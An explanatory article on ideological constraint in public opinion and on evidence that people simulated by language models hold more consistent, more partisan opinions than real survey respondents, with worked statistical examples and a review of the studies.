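# Excess ideological consistency in people simulated by language models

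## What does it mean for beliefs to be ideologically consistent?

Survey researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to simulate human respondents. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question, and records the answer as if that person had given it. With a few hundred descriptions, a pollster can test a questionnaire on a simulated public before paying for real interviews.

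People simulated by language models tend to have more consistent opinions than real people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), for instance, found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those in human samples. This is a problem for forecasting public opinion. It may also be a problem for the more ambitious idea of working out simulated people's idealized values, meaning what a person would value after better information and reflection, under some stated procedure. But "consistent" has several meanings, and a simulated person can be too consistent in one sense and not consistent enough in another.

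### Belief systems and constraint

A belief system is a set of attitudes on different matters and the ties between them. Converse (1964) established the term in political science with *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. He called these ties "constraint" and gave the word a static and a dynamic sense. Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. For example, Converse reasoned that an American who opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalizing industries, federal aid to education and a steeply progressive income tax.

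Dynamic constraint is the probability that changing one belief would force a compensating change in another. Converse's example is a voter who favors a policy, likes a party, and knows that the party backs the policy. If the party then turns against the policy, the voter has to change their view of one or the other. A voter who sticks with the party and stops favoring the policy shows that the party was more central to their beliefs.

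Survey researchers nearly always measure static constraint, because they can compute it from one round of interviews. So when they refer to constraint, they mean how well one can predict a person's attitude on one issue from that person's attitudes on other issues, measured across a population.

Ideological consistency means, more narrowly, holding the positions that a recognized ideology or party bundles together. These bundles owe a good deal to history. By the 1960s the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but Converse pointed out that some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left, which people justified equally well from temperance doctrine. The Shakers, a religious sect, withdrew from the secular world much as the Amish did, but they prized labor-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine,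 which surprised visitors who expected an Amish distaste for machinery. People inside each of these movements felt that one position followed from another, but Converse thought the ties were mostly social, with a few thinkers putting a package together and everyone else receiving it whole.

### Logic, stability and a person's own reasons

Logical consistency is a much weaker requirement. Converse's example of a purely logical constraint is that nobody can coherently want higher government spending, lower government revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. Few political issues are logically connected in this way. A person can combine any view on abortion with any view on the top rate of income tax without contradiction.

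Even when ideas are logically connected, the connection influences people's beliefs only if they think about the ideas together. Converse described an experiment in which the psychologist McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out that they were connected. When the students filled in the questionnaire again a week later, their answers contradicted one another measurably less. Thinking about the related ideas at about the same time seems to have been enough to make their answers more consistent.

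Stability over time is different from ideological consistency. Researchers measure it by test-retest reliability, which is how closely a respondent's answers agree when an interviewer asks the same questions twice. Answers may differ because the respondent has changed their mind or because of response noise, which is variation that reflects no lasting difference in attitude. One source of noise is the non-attitude, an answer given to a survey question by someone who has no settled view on it. Stability does not require ideology. For example, someone may believe for forty years that taxes are too high and that guns are too easy to buy, and give the same two answers in every survey.

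The last kind of consistency is coherence by a person's own reasons, which is the hardest to observe. An American might oppose abortion, oppose the death penalty and want a generous welfare state, all because she thinks every human life deserves protection. She scores as ideologically mixed, since the first position is typical of Republicans and the other two of Democrats, but by her own reasoning she is entirely coherent. Her neighbor might have picked up every position of one party from friends and television and be unable to explain what connects them. He is ideologically consistent, though there may be very little reasoning behind his positions. Converse distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. Someone who knows why two ideas belong together must also know that they are supposed to, but many people know that much without knowing why.

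A correlation cannot distinguish these two neighbors, because it is calculated across a population and not from one person's single set of answers. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) accordingly treats constraint as a property of a country, and computes the correlation between two dimensions of attitude only where at least 200 respondents have a position on both. The correlation also depends on which group is measured. Among the countries that the study classed as coherent, the median correlation was 0.10 in the third of respondents with the least interest in politics and 0.26 in the third with the most. So the level of constraint in a public is not evidence of whether its members are confused or have thought things through.

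### How a persona prompt produces a respondent

A simulated respondent is a language model answering survey questions in the role of a described person, and a persona prompt is the text that tells the model whom to play. Bang and colleagues built their basic prompts from six traits of each real respondent in a survey: age, gender, race, education, party identification and ideology. The wording runs along the lines of "You are a 45-year-old White man ... a strong Republican", and the survey question follows with its numbered answer options. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The researchers could therefore read off the probability of each option's number and draw one answer at random in those proportions. If the model puts 80% on "oppose" and 20% on "support", one draw in five comes out as support. They did this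 for every person and every question, and compared the resulting table of answers with the human one. (For a commercial model that does not expose its probabilities, they collected one answer to each question, all in a single reply.)

When researchers draw the answers separately in this way, only the description in the prompt connects them. Any correlation between answers across the simulated public therefore has to come from the traits in that description, which usually include party.

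### Two parties and two questions

A hypothetical example shows how party alone can produce very different amounts of constraint. Suppose a public consists of two parties of equal size, and a survey asks two yes/no questions. In one party, 70% of members say yes to each question, and in the other, 30% do. Within each party the two answers are independent, so knowing a member's first answer doesn't help predict the second. The topline, the overall distribution of answers to a question, is 50% yes for both.

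The answers still correlate across the whole public, because a person who says yes to the first question is more likely to belong to the yes-leaning party. The share of people who say yes twice is the average of 0.7² and 0.3², or 29%, whereas it would be 25% if the answers were unrelated. If yes is scored as 1 and no as 0, that extra 0.04 is the covariance of the two answers. Each answer has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.04 divided by 0.25, or 0.16. With equal parties and 50% toplines, the correlation is the square of the gap between the parties, here 0.4².

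Now suppose a simulator exaggerates the difference, so that 95% of one party and 5% of the other say yes to each question. Both toplines stay at 50%, but the gap is now 0.9 and the correlation 0.81. The share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other falls from 42% to 9.5%.

The party share of variance, the proportion of variation in answers that party identification alone explains, also rises. In the first public, the party averages lie 0.2 above and below the overall average, so party accounts for 0.2², or 0.04, of a total variance of 0.25, a share of 0.16. In the exaggerated public, the party averages lie 0.45 above and below the overall average, so the share is 0.45²/0.25, or 0.81. The members of each party also grow more alike. The within-party standard deviation, which measures how far members typically fall from their party's average, drops from √(0.7 × 0.3), about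 0.46, to √(0.95 × 0.05), about 0.22.

The correlation and the party share match here only because nothing besides party links the answers. In a real population, religion or personal values may also link two opinions among people who vote the same way. *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) therefore distinguishes issue alignment, the association between attitudes on different issues, from partisan alignment, the association between attitudes and parties.

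A pollster who checked only the overall results for each question would find nothing wrong with the public with exaggerated consistency. For this reason, *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) tests the relationships between variables as a separate level, and advises evaluators to count relationships cleaner than those in the human data as a failure, even if they look impressive.

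Two different publics fit the 70/30 description, and the difference matters a good deal for simulated people. In the first public, 70% of one party's members always say yes and the other 30% always say no, with the proportions reversed in the other party. In the second, each member of one party has a 70% chance of saying yes on each occasion, and each member of the other has a 30% chance. The toplines, the correlation, the party share and the within-party standard deviation are the same in both publics. But if the pollster asks everyone again ten days later, the test-retest reliability is 1 in the first public and only 0.16 in the second. Variety within a party can come from lasting differences between people or from noise, and a single wave of answers is not enough to tell which.

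### Ten questions

Real surveys ask more than two questions, so researchers use a single number to summarize the whole table of correlations. The simplest is the cross-issue correlation, the average size of the correlation between answers on unrelated issues. Bang and colleagues use absolute values, because a correlation's sign flips if one of the questions is worded the other way round. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) uses two measures that summarize all the correlations jointly.

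One is the first-component share: the share of all variation in answers that one underlying dimension accounts for. The technique behind it, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from person to person. Let the two parties in the example answer ten questions, with the same percentages throughout, so that every pair of questions has the same correlation r. No question stands out, so the best weighted sum treats all ten alike. Rescale each question to a variance of 1, for a total of 10. The method requires the squared weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√10, and the weighted sum then has a variance of (10 + 90r)/10, or 1 + 9r. Divided by the total, this gives

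first-component share = (1 + 9r)/10

which is 0.24 when r is 0.16 and 0.83 when r is 0.81. Ten completely unrelated questions would still give 0.10. The floor is one divided by the number of questions, so shares from a short survey and a long one are not directly comparable.

The other summary is effective dependence, which uses the determinant of the correlation matrix. The matrix is the square table that lists the correlation of every question with every other. Its determinant is a single number, equal to 1 when no two questions correlate and to 0 when the answers to some questions fix the answer to another exactly. It has a fairly concrete reading. Put the questions in any order, predict each one from those before it by linear regression, and note what proportion of its variance the prediction leaves unexplained. The determinant is the product of those proportions. With p questions there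 are p − 1 of them, since the first question has nothing before it, and the (p − 1)th root of the product is their geometric mean. Writing |R| for the determinant,

effective dependence = 1 − |R|^(1/(p − 1))

so the measure is roughly the proportion of variance in one answer that other answers explain. Peña and Rodríguez (2000) introduced it in a working paper as an average squared correlation, and with just two questions it does equal r². The name "effective dependence" comes from the journal version, Peña and Rodríguez (2003), *Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence*.

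When all ten questions correlate equally, |R| is (1 − r)⁹ × (1 + 9r), and the two summaries run as follows.

| Correlation between every pair of questions | First-component share | Effective dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.16 (parties at 70% and 30%) | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 0.81 (parties at 95% and 5%) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Peña and Rodríguez take the pth root instead for a related measure called effective variance. Doing so here would lower the 0.76 to 0.72 and leave the 0.07 unchanged to two decimal places.

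The two summaries can usefully disagree. Suppose five economic questions correlate with one another at 0.81, as do five moral questions, but the two groups are uncorrelated. Effective dependence is then 0.69, not far below its value when all ten questions correlate that strongly. The first-component share is only 0.42, because a single left-right line cannot summarize people who vary in two separate ways.

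Studies are also hard to compare when they use different kinds of correlation. Barrie and Cerina start from polychoric correlations, which treat each yes or no as reflecting an underlying graded opinion and estimate how those opinions correlate. These estimates are higher than ordinary correlations. In the two-party example, 0.16 would become 0.25, and 0.81 would become 0.96. The same exaggeration therefore looks about fivefold with ordinary correlations and a little under fourfold with polychoric ones.

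## How loosely do real people's political beliefs hang together?

Whether a simulated public is too consistent depends on how consistent real publics are. Political scientists mostly agree that ordinary people's opinions on different issues correlate weakly, but they disagree about why. People may have no settled view on many issues, surveys may measure settled views poorly, or people may hold settled views in combinations that no party offers.

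### Candidates and voters in 1958

The best-known comparison comes from Converse. In 1958 researchers asked much the same questions of candidates for the US Congress and a national sample of the electorate. Four questions concerned domestic policy: guaranteed employment, federal aid to education, whether government or private business should handle housing and electric power, and fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing. Three concerned foreign policy: economic aid, military aid (the public was asked instead about keeping soldiers abroad) and isolationism. Converse measured the association between every pair of answers with a coefficient that, like a correlation, is 0 when one answer does not help predict the other. The averages below ignore whether each coefficient is positive or negative.

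| Pair of answers | Candidates for Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on domestic issues predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than voters' opinions on one domestic issue predicted their opinions on another. Party preference was a very weak predictor of a voter's opinions.

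Some associations also ran in opposite directions among candidates and the public. Candidates who favored federal aid to education tended to reject isolationism, as liberals of the time did. The coefficient for this pair was 0.35 among candidates and −0.17 among the public. Using the candidates' pattern to predict ordinary voters' views on this pair would have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

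The public's answers were strongly associated when the questions named a familiar social group. The national sample also answered a question about desegregating schools, and the association between those answers and the ones about fair treatment in jobs and housing was 0.57, higher than for any pair used in the table's public column. The candidates' coefficient for a roughly similar pair was only 0.31. Converse's explanation is that many voters answered both questions according to how they felt about Black Americans, while some candidates also considered whether the federal government should fund schools at all. The constraint measured in a public therefore depends partly on which questions are in the survey.

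### How voters judged the parties

People don't need to state an organizing principle to give matching answers, so the weak associations count against the possible objection that ordinary people have organized beliefs but can't put the principle into words. Converse also looked at what people said in 1956 when they judged the parties and candidates in their own words.

Only 2.5% of respondents relied on an abstract standard to judge parties, nearly always the liberal-conservative scale. Another 9% mentioned such a standard without depending on it much or clearly understanding it. The largest group, 42%, judged parties by how they would treat particular groups, such as farmers or working people. Another 24% praised or blamed a party for the state of the times, or for one policy that affected them, and 22.5% mentioned no policy.

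One respondent called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man and he was a working man. But when he was asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he firmly said yes. His belief system linked Socialists, workers and the rich, but little else. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to think.

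Many more people recognized the ideological labels than used them unprompted. When interviewers returned to the same sample in 1960, they asked which party was more conservative and what that meant. Slightly more than half gave a reasonable answer, while 37% could supply no meaning. Only 17% explained the difference in broad terms, such as attitudes to change or to the welfare state. Most of the others who had the labels right thought the difference was whether a party spent or saved money.

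### Opinions that flip between interviews

Even if constraint is weak across a population, individuals could still have well-organized belief systems that differ from person to person. Converse recognized this objection and proposed testing it by interviewing the same people again. If opinions fit together in a person's own mind, they should at least be stable, so the person should give the same answers each time.

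On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in two interviews roughly two years apart, when 50% would have done so by chance. Converse had no repeated interviews with politicians, but he estimated from their voting records that about 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

It helps to work out how many real opinions thirteen in twenty would imply. Suppose that a share s of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin. The proportion who take the same side twice is then

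s + (1 − s)/2

and setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. On these assumptions only 30% of the public had an opinion on the typical issue. Eighteen in twenty would imply 80%.

Converse took the coin-flipping assumption seriously because people's answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. If people had changed their minds gradually, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which one part of the public holds perfectly stable opinions and the rest answer at random. For the question about private business, housing and power, the model fit the three rounds of interviews almost perfectly, with less than 20% of the electorate in the stable part. It fit the other issues somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had genuinely changed their minds.

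Converse called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public", and the members varied from issue to issue. Someone who cared about race might ignore foreign aid, for example. Among people who belonged to the issue publics for both of two questions, the associations between answers looked more like those of the candidates. Much of the looseness in the public's beliefs therefore came from people answering questions on which they had no real opinion.

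### Vague questions

Equal correlations over time could mean either that people lack opinions or that they have opinions the survey measures badly. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion but the survey question is vague, so each answer misses that opinion by a random amount. Answers given two years apart will then match as well as answers given four years apart, because the errors are new each time and the opinions don't change.

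Achen (1975) built a model of this second kind in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*. After estimating how vague the questions and answer categories were, Achen attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions rather than the respondents.

Measurement error weakens the correlation between issues as well as the correlation over time. When the errors in two answers are independent,

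observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second)

If two opinions truly correlate at 0.5 and each question has a reliability of 0.4, the correlation measured in the survey will be 0.2. A fairly ideological public could therefore produce correlations as low as those in Converse's table.

One remedy is to ask several questions about the same area and average the answers, so that random errors partly cancel. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued for this in *The Strength of Issues*. With scales of 25 questions, opinions become about as stable as party identification, whose correlation between two interviews is typically 0.75 to 0.85. The average difference in stability between people with high and low political knowledge was only 0.15. If instability came from ignorance, as Converse argued, the least informed people should have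 been much less stable than the best informed.

### Knowing where the parties stand

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, argued that earlier researchers had looked at the wrong kind of knowledge. Someone may know how long a senator's term lasts without knowing which party wants to expand public health insurance. The three researchers used surveys that asked people to place themselves and the candidates or parties on the same issue scales. A respondent counted as knowing what goes with what on an issue only if they placed the two sides in the right order on its scale in both interviews.

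One of these surveys interviewed Americans in 1972 and again in 1976 about four economic questions: taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. As Ansolabehere and colleagues would expect, averaging the four answers raised the correlation between the two years, from 0.43 for single questions to 0.61. General political knowledge made little difference (the correlation was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable), but knowing the candidates' positions made a very large difference.

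| Issues on which the respondent placed the candidates correctly | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 8% |

Across six such four-question scales from American and British surveys, the average correlation was 0.34 for people who placed the two sides correctly on no issue and 0.82 for people who did so on all four. If vague questions were the whole explanation, averaging the four answers should have made the people who didn't know the two sides' positions stable too.

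The pattern also held within individuals. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it, so differences between people in age or attention to the survey can't fully explain the pattern. The effect was about twice as large when the person initially agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

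A defender of Achen could reply that a question about government and private enterprise is less vague to someone who has followed the argument. That is probably true, but Converse had already pointed out that if a question works perfectly for one group of people and fails for another, the question alone can't explain the unreliability. People also don't need the parties' help to form views on every issue. Even respondents who couldn't place the parties had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children between districts to desegregate schools.

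But a stable opinion isn't necessarily a considered one. Freeder and colleagues left open whether people adopt their party's positions or learn the parties' positions because they already care about the issue. In a working paper on opinion stability, Dias noted that researchers have worried for decades about unstable opinions but have hardly tested whether stable ones are more principled.

### Mixed considerations

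Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer an interviewer's question from whichever ones come to mind. On this account, a person doesn't lack an opinion but doesn't have a single true one either. A voter asked about welfare may think of a struggling cousin one year and of a recent tax bill the next.

Suppose 70% of a person's considerations favor a policy and the rest count against it. In each interview, three considerations come to mind at random, and the majority decides the answer. The person will support the policy 78% of the time and give the same answer in two separate interviews 66% of the time. This is close to Converse's 65%, even though the person has thought of many reasons and clearly leans one way.

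In this account, people who know their party's line give more stable answers because they have mostly accepted messages from their own side, so whatever comes to mind favors that side. It also predicts that people with mixed feelings will change their answers more often, but studies of ambivalence have found conflicting evidence. The account still matters for interpreting any single survey, because response noise may reflect real reasons on both sides. Treating all of it as error or ignorance rules out that possibility.

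### Party lines and personal departures

People may also have firm opinions that don't follow ideological lines. Bang and colleagues cite Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) for evidence of "partisans without constraint", people who sort themselves into parties without becoming ideologically consistent.

In the two-party example, the correlation between two answers was the square of the gap between the parties, so if the parties are 30 percentage points apart on both issues, the answers have a correlation of only 0.09. Sorting can also happen without anybody changing an opinion. If conservative Democrats become Republicans and keep all their views, party predicts opinions better, but the correlations between issues don't change.

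Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, measured how much of people's variation is ideological and how much is personal. They used a survey that asked Americans 13 policy questions in January 2014 and again in late February, with 1,137 people in the first round and 513 of them in the second. Each question offered a range of specific policies from far left to far right. The researchers treated each answer as the visible result of an underlying score with three parts:

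score = (weight of ideology on this issue × the person's ideology) + the person's lasting view on this issue + variation on this occasion

A person's ideology is the same number for every issue. The lasting view is whatever stays the same in both interviews but can't be predicted from ideology, and the third part is whatever changes between interviews. The model assumes that the three parts are independent, so their variances add up to the total, and each part has a share of it.

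On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation in people's opinions, lasting personal views for 42% and instability for 45% (the figures are rounded). So most of the stable variation was personal rather than ideological. Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care were the most ideological issues. Views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable, but a person's other opinions hardly predicted them. Views on unions were unstable and unideological.

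These shares do much to settle the dispute about measurement error. In this model, two issues with average shares correlate at 0.14, because ideology is the only thing they have in common. If a perfect survey removed all the instability, the correlation would rise to 0.14/0.55, or about 0.25, so real opinions would still be loosely connected. When the researchers applied a one-round version of the model to state legislators, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation, compared with 15% for citizens on the same issues.

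The shares also explain how Ansolabehere and colleagues could find such stable scales in a public with such loosely organized opinions. If we average a person's answers to ten questions that each have the average shares, the variance from ideology is still 0.14, because ideology pushes all ten answers in the same direction. The personal views and the instability differ from question to question and mostly cancel, so their variances fall to about 0.042 and 0.045. The test-retest reliability of the average is then 0.182/0.227, or 0.80, compared with 0.55 for a single question. Ideology accounts for 62% of the variation in the average, compared with 14% for a single question. Averaging removes most of the personal views along with the error, so a stable scale is good evidence of a stable general leaning but poor evidence about opinions on single issues.

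Lauderdale and colleagues' figures depend somewhat on how they analyzed the data. When they allowed a second ideological dimension, ideology's share rose to 24%. When they counted only whether people wanted to move policy left, right or not at all, it rose to 20%, which suggests that people are steadier about which way they want policy to move than about how far. With only two interviews, the model also can't separate noise from real changes of mind. The issues were prominent, and the people who stayed for the second interview knew somewhat more about politics than those who left, so ideology would probably explain even less on obscure issues and among less knowledgeable people.

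### Engagement and trends

Constraint is strongest among people who pay attention to politics. In Lauderdale and colleagues' data, ideology accounted for 23% of the variation among people with above-average political knowledge, and instability for 38%. Among the others, the figures were 12% and 51%. Personal views accounted for the rest, a little under 40% in both groups, so knowledgeable people seem to depart from ideology in their personal views about as much as everyone else.

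The less knowledgeable half also organized its opinions differently. Views on guns and unions best predicted this half's other opinions, but were among the worst predictors in the more knowledgeable half. So adding noise to the usual left-right scale isn't enough to describe less engaged people.

Strength of partisanship is a poor proxy for political engagement here. Among the most politically sophisticated people in Converse's sample, independents outnumbered strong partisans. Bang and colleagues found that weaker partisans' answers were no less reliable on a retest than stronger partisans'. Someone who only leans toward a party may have definite opinions that fit neither side.

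Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether constraint has risen since Converse wrote. Surveys showed an increase after 1960, but the questions had also changed, and some critics thought the new wording had produced the increase. Rapoport (1978) also noted that almost exactly the same percentage of people judged politics in non-ideological terms in 1968 as in 1956, even though measured constraint had risen.

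The case that constraint has really increased is stronger now. Coppock and Green (2022) reviewed later research and concluded that constraint seems stronger than in Converse's day and may be higher outside the United States. They also cited Jewitt and Goren (2016), which found increases only among the most interested and active people. Ordinary voters' opinions still correlate weakly across policy areas, both in absolute terms and compared with those of elites. Coppock and Green describe members of Congress as holding opinions that predictably reflect the worldview of the left or the right.

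*Static stability and evolving constraint* finds more coherence in the public's political beliefs. It compares surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, each of which interviewed its respondents more than once, using a statistical model that separates what several questions about an issue area share from the effects of how each question is asked. It finds surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods and a rise in ideological thinking at every level of political sophistication. Its disagreement with Freeder and colleagues about stability may arise partly because they measure different things. A model of what several questions share, like an average of the answers, leaves out people's particular views on single proposals. The disagreement over whether constraint also rose among people who pay little attention to politics is harder to reconcile.

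Some pairs of opinions on different topics now correlate strongly. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements about society. Agreement that the government should prioritize climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society. Few pairs were linked that strongly. Correlations across all 2,016 pairs ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 and were roughly bell-shaped in distribution. The participants came from an online recruitment service and more than half were Democrats, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole country.

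### What a faithful simulator would have to reproduce

A simulator that aims to reproduce a real public therefore has to give most people weakly connected opinions while keeping the strong connections that do exist. Opinions on climate and guns should correlate, as should answers to questions about the same familiar social group, while opinions on immigration and marijuana should be mostly independent of other opinions.

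A simulator also has to reproduce which people hold consistent beliefs. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.5 among the most engaged fifth of a public and at 0.05 among everyone else, with the same averages and spread in both groups. The correlation for the whole public is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.14. A simulator could match that figure exactly by making everyone mildly ideological, and an evaluator would notice only by calculating the correlation separately for engaged and unengaged people. A persona prompt that gives party and ideology, but not how closely the person follows politics, doesn't specify which group the model should simulate.

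A simulated person's departures from the party line need to last. If a simulated Republican wants stricter gun laws today, she should normally still want them next week, and that opinion shouldn't automatically make her liberal on taxes. By Lauderdale and colleagues' figures, lasting personal views account for three times as much variation as ideology does, but a basic persona prompt doesn't specify how a particular person departs from the party line.

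How much instability to add depends on the purpose. A pollster who wants to predict the results of a real survey needs simulated people who misread questions and change their answers about as often as real respondents do. Someone who wants to represent what a person thinks would leave out the misreadings but keep the conflicting considerations. However, two rounds of survey answers don't show whether a person's answer changed because of a misreading or because of conflicting considerations.

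## Are simulated members of the public more consistent than real ones?

Most direct comparisons have found that simulated publics are more ideologically consistent than the real publics they represent. The first warning came from a 2023 test in which political scientists had OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play thousands of real respondents to an American election survey and rate their feelings toward groups such as liberals, Muslims and the two parties. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) recount in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that the model got the overall results roughly right, but failed to reproduce how people's opinions depended on their characteristics and exaggerated the ideological distance between partisans.

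ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, and feelings about groups are only indirect evidence of how opinions on policy are related. Researchers have since tested dozens of newer models, and in 2026 several teams measured the connections between opinions directly.

### Fifty-two questions and 28 models

Barrie and Cerina made the broadest of these comparisons. They gave 28 language models personas built from demographic traits and had them answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. They then estimated the polychoric correlation between every pair of questions, 1,326 pairs in all, for each model and for the real respondents.

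The human correlations are uncertain because the survey reached a limited number of people and some answers are missing. To account for the limited sample, Barrie and Cerina used bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the actual respondents and repeating the calculation on each. For the missing answers, they used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible answers. Together, the two techniques give a range of values for the real public's constraint. If a simulated public falls well outside that range, sampling luck can't explain the difference.

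Constraint was substantially higher in the simulated publics than in the real ones, both by the first-component share and by effective dependence. The two measures can give different results, so their agreement supports the finding.

Barrie and Cerina next controlled for the traits in the persona prompts, which means measuring how strongly opinions correlate among people with the same description. Constraint fell among both real and simulated people, but far more among the simulated ones. The two-party example suggests a possible reason. Party produced all of the 0.81 correlation in the exaggerated public, so the correlation among members of one party would be 0. Among real people with identical descriptions, some opinions still correlate because of religion and personal values.

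The simulated publics also lacked some of the structure that real opinions have. Barrie and Cerina measured how much the simulated respondents varied along each dimension on which real respondents vary. The leading dimension accounted for more of the variation than it does among real respondents, and the secondary dimensions were partly missing.

Suppose, for example, that among real people, two economic questions correlate at 0.4, as do two moral questions, while an economic and a moral question correlate at 0.1. With five questions of each kind, the leading dimension runs from left to right on all ten and accounts for 31% of the variation in answers. The second dimension separates people who are left-wing on economics and traditional on morality from people who are the reverse, and it accounts for 21%. Now suppose that the simulated correlations are 0.6 within a topic and 0.5 between topics.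 The leading dimension grows to 59% and the second shrinks to 9%, slightly less than the 10% that a single question unrelated to the others would account for. People who are left-wing on economics and traditional on morality are much rarer in the simulated public, even though every pair of questions still correlates in the right direction.

### How large is the excess?

Bang and colleagues measured the gap in three American surveys. In the first, 622 workers from Amazon's online task marketplace answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents and 12 questions on subjects from redistribution to sexual morality. Barrie and Cerina also used that survey, so this evidence overlaps with theirs. In the third, 1,284 people said how much the federal government should spend in five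 areas.

The researchers tested two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier commercial model, on the first survey only. To see how much difference chance could produce, they split each survey's real respondents into two random halves and compared the halves. The table gives every result as a multiple of the human value, so a perfect simulation would score about 1.

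| Statistic, relative to real respondents | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol | Other real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-issue correlation | 1.58 to 2.36 | 2.04 to 3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98 to 1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.39 to 1.84 | 1.56 to 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Party share of variance | 2.46 to 3.18 | 3.21 to 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01 to 1.20 |

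Every figure for the simulations lies well outside the range for two groups of real people. The excess was largest where real people's opinions are least correlated. In the two surveys that had several questions per topic, answers to questions on the same topic, which already correlate strongly among real people, were only 1.2 to 2.4 times as correlated in the simulations.

The ratio of 7.56 looks so large partly because party explains little of the variation in real people's answers. A share of variance can't exceed 100%, so party explained at most about 13% of the variation in the real answers to that survey. The ratios for cross-issue correlation probably understate the excess somewhat, because even unrelated answers correlate slightly by chance in a small sample, and ignoring the sign makes all of these chance correlations positive. When Bang and colleagues drew each answer independently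 at random from the toplines, without a language model, the cross-issue correlation in the first survey was still 0.37 times the human value.

GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every statistic. This is good evidence that excess consistency doesn't disappear as models improve, but weaker evidence that it gets worse. Unlike the other two, GPT-6.1-Sol gave all its answers in a single reply, so its earlier answers could influence its later ones. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the model from the effect of asking all the questions at once.

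A draft paper by Shor and colleagues provides some further evidence about model size. It covers 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans. They used a statistical model to place real and simulated respondents on one left-right scale, based on their answers to all 30 questions. In 26 of the 27 language models, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was larger among simulated respondents than among real ones. The median exaggeration was 120% among small models but a little over 260% among both the largest downloadable models and the commercial ones.

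The smaller models may have done better here without being more realistic. They were worse at predicting individual respondents' answers, and random errors bring the two parties closer together. Most of the models in this comparison are also at least a generation old. Because the scale has only one dimension, the method can show that simulated partisans are too far apart but not that other dimensions are missing.

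The draft also shows that, on the median policy question, every model misjudged the level of support among Republicans by more than among Democrats. With GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, the error was 24 percentage points for Republicans and 8 for Democrats. Shor and colleagues found that the simulated answers depended heavily on party and much less on any other personal detail in the description.

### Why correct toplines don't solve the problem

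Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers until the overall result for each question matched a real survey, but this removed only part of the excess consistency. On the first survey, Qwen's cross-issue correlation fell from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human value, and Gemma's fell from 2.80 to 2.43. Results were similar on the other two surveys, with ratios of about 1.4 for Qwen and between 1.7 and 2.1 for Gemma.

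For example, suppose 60% of simulated people support each of two policies, real support for both is 50%, and the two simulated answers correlate at 0.6. To correct the toplines, the adjustment turns one in six supporters of each policy into opponents, selected at random and independently for each policy. Both toplines then match real support exactly, and the correlation falls to 0.4.

The correlation fell only because the adjustment added response noise. A simulated person who changed sides did so at random and might answer differently if the pollster asked again. No simulated person gained a lasting reason to support one policy and oppose the other. If the real correlation is 0.2, the simulated public is still twice as constrained as it should be, and its answers are less stable than before.

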